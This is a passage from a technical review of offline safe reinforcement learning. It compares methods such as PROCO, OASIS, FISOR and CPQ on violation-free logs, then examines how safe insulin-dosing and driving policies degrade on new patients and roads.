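If every logged cost is 0, a cost critic that outputs 0 everywhere has no temporal-difference error to correct. The estimated cost is then below any limit, so a method with a multiplier on cost lowers the multiplier to zero and maximizes reward alone. FISOR labels every logged step −1, so it treats every logged state as feasible. CPQ still raises the estimated cost of actions that look unfamiliar, but every logged action should pass its test.

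Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for speed in a corridor of four cells, A to D, which ends at a ledge. At full speed it covers one cell per step. After braking it slides two more cells, so it stops in D if it brakes in B but goes over the ledge if it brakes in C. During logging, an operator grabs the robot whenever it enters D at full speed, and the recording ends there.

| Situation | In the log? | Recorded cost | Critic's estimate | Lowest achievable future cost |
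|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed in A | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full speed in B | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full speed in C | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full speed in D | Yes, as the last state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Over the ledge | No | None | About 0 | 1 |

The critic gives C the same estimate as A, although a fall is already unavoidable from C. Nothing in the training data favors braking in B, and the reward discourages it. After deployment there is no operator to grab the robot, so it goes over the ledge. Suppressing unfamiliar actions would not have prevented the fall, because every action that led to it was in the log.

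### Can caution alone be enough?

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if a log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will visit only safe states with high probability. In the corridor, the log has no data on what follows D at full speed, so a pessimistic learner gives D a very low value. This lowers the value of C too, so the learner brakes in B. Plain imitation doesn't take later states into account in this way, and Li and colleagues point out that it can fail when safety interventions have cut the logged trajectories short.

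The theorem depends on the learner identifying which states and actions the log covers, which is much harder with a neural network than with a table. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every transition that incurred a cost from 16 Safety-Gymnasium logs, then training two pessimistic methods that use no cost signal, ATAC and PSPI. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks and PSPI on 6. On the four circling tasks, both methods had costs between 2.4 and 6.0 times the limit.

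The limit was also loose, at 34.29 per episode, to match DSRL's average over limits of 20, 40 and 80. The lowest cost of either method on any task was about 17, so neither would have met a limit of 10 on any task. Pessimism clearly helps, but these results fall far short of the theorem's guarantee.

Another option is to tie the value estimates to the behaviour policy. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from the same problem: a learner that never observes unsafe transitions can treat unseen actions as safe and overestimate their value. They replace the usual training target, which uses the best next action, with

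r + γλ ln Σ π_b(a | s′) exp( Q(s′, a)/λ ),

where the sum runs over actions and π_b is a slightly smoothed version of the safe behaviour policy. Suppose that policy takes one action 99% of the time, with an estimated value of 5, and another 1% of the time, with a mistaken estimate of 8. The usual target would use the 8. With λ = 1, the new one uses about 5.2.

This worked well on a small grid world and on most versions of a pole-balancing task. In the two hardest versions, the method had to estimate the behaviour policy for continuous actions from data, and the estimate was poor. The learned policies appeared safe but were too cautious to perform well. The method also gives no protection in the corridor if the robot's safe drivers often held full speed in C and relied on the operator to stop the robot.

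### Turning a written rule into a cost function

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, by Ruiqi Xue, Lei Yuan and colleagues, presents PROCO, a method that aims for the hard constraint of zero cost. PROCO needs a log without violations and a written description of what counts as unsafe, which provides the information about danger that the log lacks. It can also use up to 100 unsafe samples, which Xue and colleagues kept for each task in their experiments.

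A large language model first turns the description into a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe. PROCO prompts the model to make the program a little more conservative than the description, so that it also flags states close to a violation. PROCO then checks that the program flags all the unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If the program fails either check, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

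In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The robot senses distances with a radar in 16 directions. The language model made three attempts:

| Attempt | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

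The unsafe samples were useful in a task where a walking robot must stay below a speed of 2.3415. The robot's observations include its speed only at the end of each step, so they can miss a violation when the robot briefly exceeds the limit during the step. A program with a 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 violations, and one with a 10% margin caught 99. The language model then raised the margin to 15%. Without any recorded violations, the program with the 5% margin would have looked correct.

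### Generating the missing violations

PROCO next trains a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It trains seven neural networks on the log and keeps the five that predict best on transitions held back from training. It then starts from logged states, takes the current policy's action with random noise added, and predicts one step ahead. If the program classifies any of the five predictions as unsafe, PROCO labels the imagined step unsafe. It keeps only the imagined trajectories that contain a violation. It also relabels the log itself with the program, so some logged states near a hazard now count as violations.

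The hazard critic is the same kind as FISOR's and trains on both sets of data. On imagined steps, its target uses the worst of the predicted next states:

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), max over models of V_h(s′) }.

The reward critic and the policy train only on logged transitions, so the policy never imitates an imagined action. The imagined data affect the policy only by changing the hazard estimates.

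In the corridor log, a robot at full speed advances one cell per step, so the dynamics model can predict that it will move past the end of D. The model has no information about a ledge there, but the written description mentions it. With a safety margin, the program might flag all of D as unsafe. The critic then learns that C is hazardous, because every action there leads to D. The margin also makes B hazardous, because braking in B ends in D, so the robot has to brake in A. It avoids the ledge but gives up some reward.

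The margin also limits the effect of model error. Xue and colleagues prove that if a violation is certain t steps after an infeasible state, the hazard estimate there is at least

(1 − γᵗ) h_min + γᵗ h_max − γᵗ t K δ.

Here δ is the model's error per step and K converts it into units of hazard. Suppose Kδ = 1, γ = 0.99 and the labels are FISOR's −1 and 25. The bound is about 19 if the violation is 5 steps away, stays positive up to 24 steps and is negative after that. Flagging states near a violation reduces t, which makes the critic more likely to detect the danger.

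### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues used 12 navigation and 5 speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They divided costs by 10 and counted a result of 1 or less as safe, but they trained the methods that take a cost limit with a limit of zero. They added PROCO to three existing methods and also compared it with imitation of the log (BC), CDT, and CCAC (the constraint-conditioned actor-critic from the previous section).

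| Method | Average reward | Average normalized cost | Tasks within the limit (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

The existing methods failed badly. On CarButton1, FISOR's normalized cost was 0.26 in its original test and 28.01 here. Imitation also failed on every task, even though it copied only safe behaviour.

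A separate test covered the older soft-constraint methods on the safe-only logs. PROCO's generated data reduced CPQ's average normalized cost from 17.58 to 4.33, but reduced COptiDICE's only from 3.37 to 2.95. On the HalfCheetah speed task, CPQ's cost was about 884 over 1,000 steps, so it was speeding most of the time.

A few violations in the log aren't enough for FISOR to learn a safe policy. When Xue and colleagues put back 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was still about seven times the limit, while PROCO's was about 0.75 times the limit. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO still made policies safer but lowered their reward, so it is mainly useful when violations are scarce.

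In PROCO's own results, FISOR with PROCO met the limit on 15 tasks, but its reward was below 0.1 on 7 of them. Its average cost was zero on only two tasks, so it rarely satisfied the hard constraint it was designed for. The published standard deviations also imply that on at least four of the 15 tasks, one of the three training runs exceeded the limit.

Some of the improvement might be possible without a description of the hazard. Li and colleagues' experiments included the same 12 navigation tasks, also with the violations removed. On these tasks, FISOR had an average cost of about 118 per episode, ATAC about 36, and FISOR with PROCO about 8. The comparison is rough because the teams may have filtered the logs differently, but it suggests FISOR is an especially weak starting point for logs without violations.

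### Which parts of PROCO matter

Xue and colleagues removed or changed one part of the FISOR version at a time.

| Version | Average reward | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No dynamics model, only the relabelled log | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| No relabelling of the log | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No safety margin in the cost program | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checking of the cost program | 0.15 | 1.45 |
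| No noise in the imagined actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Imagined data used to train every network | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Imagined trajectories of 5 steps instead of 1 | 0.15 | 4.41 |

Relabelling the log, without adding imagined data, reduced the average cost from FISOR's 10.70 to 1.27. The written description therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The dynamics model contributes a smaller but important part, because it brings the average below the limit.

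The average cost depended somewhat on the language model. It was 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

The last row of the table shows that using imagined data can be risky. Predicting five steps ahead instead of one raised the average cost sevenfold. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. Costs stayed below the limit on the speed tasks.

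### When the imagined violations are wrong

The dynamics model is trained on the same violation-free log, so it is least reliable near the violations it is supposed to predict. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that errors in learned models build up especially when imagined trajectories leave the training data, and that the models' uncertainty estimates can be unreliable too. The predictions of PROCO's five networks may differ in an unfamiliar state, which would make the method more cautious, but they may also share the same error. One of PROCO's theorems assumes that the true next state is always among these predictions, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that such accuracy is rare in practice.

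*In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes cutting imagined trajectories short once they stray too far from the logged ones. This is sensible for learning about reward, but here it would discard much of what PROCO needs, because real violations lie outside a violation-free log. Predicting a single step is a compromise that allows predictions outside the log but keeps them close to it.

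Xue and colleagues suggest using a more powerful dynamics model. This may reduce errors in conditions the log covers, but if no logged robot ever braked at full speed, the model would still have no examples from which to predict how far one slides. Zhang and colleagues instead build known physical laws into their model of a data centre, which gives it some basis for predictions outside the recorded conditions.

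Adding PROCO can make a policy less safe. With LSPC, it raised the normalized cost from 2.19 to 5.86 on the hopper and from 0.00 to 2.08 on the walker. These results contradict Xue and colleagues' conclusion that a policy trained with PROCO will be no less safe than one trained without it. They base that conclusion on a theorem that, regardless of model error, PROCO either leaves the hazard estimate at every logged state at least as high as before or makes it positive. But the theorem only covers estimates at logged states, and a policy with more cautious estimates can still drift into worse states.

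The description has to name the hazard in advance. If it mentions collisions but not the ledge, the program will label the ledge safe, however accurate the dynamics model is. The check against unsafe samples won't reveal the omission if all the samples are collisions. The hazard must also be detectable from the robot's observations, and PROCO doesn't yet work with camera images. If the logged robots were near a hazard only 1% of the time, the requirement to flag 10% to 30% of the log would force the language model to label many harmless states as unsafe.

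All of these tests ran in the simulators that produced the logs. If the corridor floor were wet and the robot slid through three cells instead of two, the written rule about the ledge would still be correct, but the dynamics model would predict the wrong stopping distance.

### OASIS: generating safe data instead

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) also generates training data, but its main test uses tempting logs, which, like those in the DSRL tests, have plenty of violations but few trajectories that are both safe and rewarding. Giving more weight to those trajectories helps when the log has enough of them, but Yao and colleagues found that it works poorly when they are largely missing.

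OASIS trains a diffusion model on short sequences of logged states and each sequence's total cost and reward. It then conditions the model on low cost and high reward to generate new sequences, each starting from a logged state. A second model infers the actions that would connect the generated states, and two more estimate the reward and cost of each step. BCQ-Lagrangian then trains on the generated data.

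Yao and colleagues tested this on six Bullet tasks with tempting logs and a cost limit of 20. OASIS averaged below the limit on all six, with normalized costs between 0.02 and 0.89. BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on all six when trained on the original logs, so the improvement came from the data. FISOR met the limit on five tasks but earned much less reward on the ball and car circling tasks. On the ball circling task, OASIS still produced a good policy with less than 2% as much generated data as the original log contained.

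On two of the tasks, the standard deviations imply that at least one OASIS training run exceeded the limit. Yao and colleagues say that reaching zero violations remains difficult.

OASIS would probably not help with the corridor. It learns its cost estimates from the log, so without recorded violations the estimates would be zero everywhere, and asking for a low cost would rule nothing out. Asking for a high reward would then favour sequences in which the robot holds full speed into D. PROCO avoids this because its cost labels come from the written description. Its policy is also less exposed to errors in the generated data because it never imitates that data, whereas an OASIS policy learns directly from the behaviour OASIS generates.

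## Safe policies tested on patients they were not trained on

Almost all the tests in earlier sections ran each policy in the simulator that produced its log. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained insulin-dosing policies on one virtual patient and tested them on others. Seven of the eight algorithms met clinical safety thresholds on the training patients, but all seven missed them on new patients.

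All eight algorithms learned by interacting with the simulator, so the study provides evidence about a changed population but not about learning from logged data. The closest offline equivalents are a few driving tests. In one, a method that had met its cost limit exceeded it sixfold on new roads with denser traffic.

### One patient for training, nine for testing

People with diabetes try to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin lowers it too far, which is the more urgent danger, and too little leaves it too high. Every five minutes, the policy receives a sensor reading and data on recent insulin and meals. It can recommend a bolus (a single dose of fast-acting insulin), some carbohydrate, both or neither. The simulator blocks some recommendations, such as a bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

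The simulator's ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults are adapted from UVA/Padova, a well-established family of glucose models. Each patient comes in three versions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. In type 1, the body makes no insulin and a pump supplies a steady background dose. In type 2, the body makes some insulin but responds to it weakly.

For each algorithm, diabetes type and age group, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on the first patient and tested it on the other nine. The patients differ in weight, insulin sensitivity and how fast they absorb food. The children alone range from 23.7 to 45.5 kg. The policy's inputs don't include insulin sensitivity, so they don't directly show how strongly a patient will react to insulin.

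Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. A policy that gives two units at a reading of 180 mg/dL lowers glucose to a healthy 100. In a patient whose glucose falls by 60 mg/dL per unit, the same dose from the same reading lowers it to 60, which is too low.

The training cost at a glucose level G is 0.35 times the sum of these terms, each of which counts only when G is outside the relevant threshold:

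- 3 × (70 − G)/20 for low glucose, plus 10 × ((54 − G)/20)² for severely low glucose
- (G − 180)/50 for high glucose, plus 4 × ((G − 250)/50)² for severely high glucose.

Two further terms penalize glucose that is falling fast or is high and still rising. The cost per step is 1.19 at a steady 50 mg/dL and 0.14 at a steady 200 mg/dL, although both are 20 mg/dL outside the healthy range.

### From the training patients to new ones

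All eight algorithms had a cost limit of 100, and each training episode lasted one day. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO weight cost with a multiplier. CPO, FOCOPS, PCPO and CUP build the limit into each policy update, while CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

The table gives the share of time that glucose spent in the healthy range and a clinical risk index that penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose. The figures are averages over the diabetes types and age groups.

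| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
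| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues use a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe performance. The first seven algorithms met both thresholds on the training patients but met neither on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. Under CPO, the training patients spent about 3 hours a day outside the range, compared with about 5.6 hours for the new patients. PCPO had already failed in training, so its results are weak evidence about generalization.

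These thresholds differ from the cost limit because Kwon and colleagues deliberately judged the policies by clinical measures instead of the training cost. Their results therefore don't give a normalized cost. The two standards can also disagree. If the limit of 100 applies to the total over a day's 288 steps, a policy that held glucose at a steady 229 would meet it, with a cost of about 99, even though glucose would never be in the healthy range.

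Episode length doesn't explain the gap, because both sets of results come from seven-day tests. But the first patient in each group may be easier to treat. Training a policy directly on each new patient would have shown how much time in range was achievable, and so how much of the loss came from the change of patient. Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient to represent a shortage of patient data, which makes the test severe. A policy trained on many patients would probably lose less time in range.

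### What carries over to offline learning

Each policy trained for 5 million simulator steps, equivalent to about 48 years of treating one patient. The policies could correct their estimates by trial, so policy drift was a much smaller problem than it would be offline, but they still became less safe when the patient changed.

The same reason holds for offline methods. A new patient changes the transition probabilities, just as an icy road does. If a hospital trained CPQ or FISOR on adults' records and used the policy to treat children, the bounds in earlier sections would not apply.

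The size of the loss can't be assumed to be the same for an offline policy. An offline policy might do worse, because gaps in its log would cause additional errors. It might also do better, because a hospital's log would normally include many patients and contain a wider range of responses to insulin than one patient can provide.

In this family of simulators, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) used the offline methods BCQ, CQL and TD3-BC with the 30 virtual patients. Time in range rose from 61.6% under an existing controller to 65.3%, with no increase in low-glucose events. This result does not measure what happens when the patients change. According to Kwon and colleagues, earlier work on diabetes control, including offline work, typically assumes that training and testing have the same dynamics.

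### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks a trained policy's recommendations before the patient receives them. The policy itself doesn't change. The shield's response depends on the current reading:

- **Below 60 mg/dL**, it steers the policy towards rescue carbohydrates and away from insulin.
- **From 60 up to 80**, it makes no forecasts, because small amounts of noise there caused repeated and unnecessary corrections.
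- **At 80 or above**, it takes the policy's most likely bolus sizes and combines each with every possible meal size. It forecasts glucose for each combination and penalizes those that would take it below 80 or too close to 180.

The forecasts come from a dynamics model trained on 15 days of simulated records per age group. The model learns several typical patterns of glucose change, then fits a weighted mixture of them to the patient's own recent data. This gives the shield information about the new patient that the policy never had in training. The shield needs enough of the patient's history before it can forecast, and relies on fixed rules until then.

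A penalty makes an action less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, a penalty of −5 multiplies the dangerous dose's weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, which cuts its probability to about 6%. If the policy started at 99.9%, the same penalty would leave it at 87%. Kwon and colleagues also tried much stricter penalties of −10 and −15, but this kind of shield still depends on the policy giving reasonable alternatives enough probability, and it did little for PCPO.

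The shield's threshold of 80 is 10 above the clinical limit of 70, and a theorem supports this margin. If the model overestimates glucose by at most 10 throughout the forecast with probability p, then a permitted action keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least p. Kwon and colleagues justify the margin by noting that it is about twice the model's typical error of 4.4.

The paper's breakdown by patient group suggests that a margin of 10 is optimistic. On unseen test data, the average error was 30.0 for children with type 1 diabetes, 16.3 for adolescents and 12.8 for adults. It was above 10 in five of the nine combinations of age and diabetes type. Some of these errors may be harmless underestimates, but a margin of 10 probably gives little assurance when the average error is 30.

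### How much the shield helped

The paper's abstract reports 13–14% gains in time in range for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. These gains are in percentage points and apply only to type 2 patients with a pump.

| Diabetes type | PPO-Lagrangian alone | With shield | CPO alone | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 77.54% | 85.59% | 80.80% | 85.50% |
| Type 2 with pump | 78.80% | 92.95% | 81.51% | 95.05% |
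| Type 2 without pump | 77.29% | 81.75% | 74.85% | 80.02% |

In relative terms, the gains for type 2 patients with a pump are larger, at about 18% and 17%. Across the three types, the average gain is 8.9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.8 for CPO. In a separate test in the same paper, the average gains are smaller, at 5.6 and 3.5 points when patients follow every recommendation and 5.0 and 3.6 when they follow only half.

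The eight algorithms and three diabetes types give 24 combinations. On new patients, 2 of these met both clinical thresholds (a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5) without the shield, and 14 did with it. The other ten still fell short of a standard that most of the policies had met on their training patients.

Forecasting also worked better than fixed rules. Kwon and colleagues compared the forecasting shield with a simple one that suspends insulin when glucose is low or falling towards a low level. For type 1 patients treated by CPO, the simple shield cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, a larger reduction than the forecasting shield's 5.5%. But the simple shield often overcorrected. With PPO-Lagrangian, it raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and reduced time in range from 78.7% to 73.2%.

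The same kind of shield could check an offline policy, since it needs only the policy's action probabilities and a dynamics model, which can be trained on logged data. Unless the data cover how varied patients respond to a wide range of doses, the model would have to extrapolate, as PROCO's does. Forecasting also made the tests roughly 30 to 40 times slower, which may be acceptable for a decision every five minutes but not for a car that must act several times a second.

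### Offline driving policies on new roads

*Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of offline safe policies in a changed setting. It used 2,000 logged MetaDrive trajectories from drivers of varying aggressiveness. The cost was 1 for a collision, 1 for leaving the road and a small amount for each step above 40 km/h. The limit was 1 per episode, so an episode's total cost is also its normalized cost.

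In the first setting, the main difficulty was learning from imperfect drivers. In the second, the test roads had different layouts and 1.5 times as much traffic as the roads in the log. "Arrived" means the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Method | Cost, first setting | Arrived | Cost, changed roads and traffic | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 12.79 | 47% | 9.44 | 12% |
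| BEAR-Lagrangian | 4.46 | 72% | 7.86 | 32% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.89 | 79% | 6.22 | 39% |
| CPQ | 1.05 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |

BCQ-Lagrangian is the clearest example of a policy that met the cost limit in one setting and exceeded it in another. An episode ends at the first collision or departure from the road, so these can account for at most 2 of its cost of 6.22, and the rest must come from speeding. The fall in arrivals from 79% to 39% is therefore better evidence of serious failures than the cost. Both figures matter, since the imitation policy's cost fell on the changed roads, possibly because crashes ended more of its episodes before it could speed for long.

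CPQ met the limit in the changed setting by staying near the start, much as it seems to have done in DSRL's driving tasks.

FUSION, Lin and colleagues' own method, stayed within the limit in both settings. Like CDT, it is a transformer that takes reward and cost targets, but it also learns to predict the next state, reward and cost. A second training objective gives two states similar internal representations if they lead to similar rewards, costs and next states. This is meant to make the policy respond to what matters for safety, such as the gap to the car ahead, and ignore incidental features of the logged roads. Without this objective, FUSION's cost on the changed roads was 5.60. Even with it, the average cost rose from 52% of the limit to 90%.

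Koirala and colleagues' test of LSPC also used MetaDrive, and both agents stayed within every limit. The two studies suggest that the effect of new roads and heavier traffic depends strongly on the method. But they used different logs and cost functions, so they can't show whether LSPC would have passed Lin and colleagues' test.

### A new town without a cost limit

*DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested offline driving policies in CARLA, a more realistic simulator. The policies learned from a log of more than 7,000 trajectories from one town, then drove in that town and in another with a different road layout. Collisions and leaving the road each reduced the reward by 100, but there was no cost limit. An episode counted as a success if the car avoided both for up to 1,000 steps. The table shows success rates over 100 episodes with 60 other vehicles.

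| Method | Logged town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | 72% | 35% |
| Diffusion-QL | 77% | 66% |
| OptiDICE | 17% | 7% |
| CQL | 74% | 70% |
| DiDrive | 85% | 81% |
| IQL | 33% | 58% |
| QGPO | 9% | 49% |

TD3-BC's failure rate more than doubled, from 28% to 65%. The four-point drops for CQL and DiDrive are small enough to be chance, and QGPO and IQL did better in the new town. QGPO's improvement is misleading because its average distance fell from 103 to 58 metres, and a car that barely moves can still count as a success. IQL also drove slightly further, perhaps because the new town was easier for it. As with the diabetes patients, a policy trained in the new setting would help separate the effect of the change from the difficulty of the setting.

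*RT-Safe* (October 2026), a benchmark, also tested an offline policy built on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on two maps it hadn't trained on. The policy had 3.7 collisions per 100 metres of progress, a rate 4.8 times lower than that of a vision-language model that simply followed a prompt. The comparison shows that offline training helped on unfamiliar maps, but not how much safety the policy lost by leaving its training maps. This test had no cost limit either.

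### Logs from several environments

One possible remedy is to collect logs from several environments, so that the learner sees how conditions vary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that ordinary offline methods fail to generalize to unseen environments. They propose two methods that train on logs from several environments and use pessimistic value estimates, and prove that both can find a near-optimal policy for new environments. Their result applies to reward and doesn't bound a safety cost.

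*MESA* (2021) applies the idea to safety. It learns about constraints from the logs of several environments with different dynamics, then adapts quickly to a new environment. These logs could include accident records from earlier robots. Kwon and colleagues caution that adapting a safe policy to a new task often takes a lot of interaction and may violate the constraints in the process. A patient could therefore receive unsafe doses while the policy adapts.

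There is little direct evidence on how offline safe policies perform in changed settings. Lin and colleagues and Koirala and colleagues ran tests with cost limits, but both used the same driving simulator and changed only roads and traffic. None of the studies described here tested an offline policy with a cost limit on new patients, slippery surfaces or worn brakes. Researchers could fill part of this gap with the diabetes simulator by training CPQ, COptiDICE and FISOR on logs from some patients, running the policies on others, and comparing the costs with those of policies trained on the new patients' own logs.
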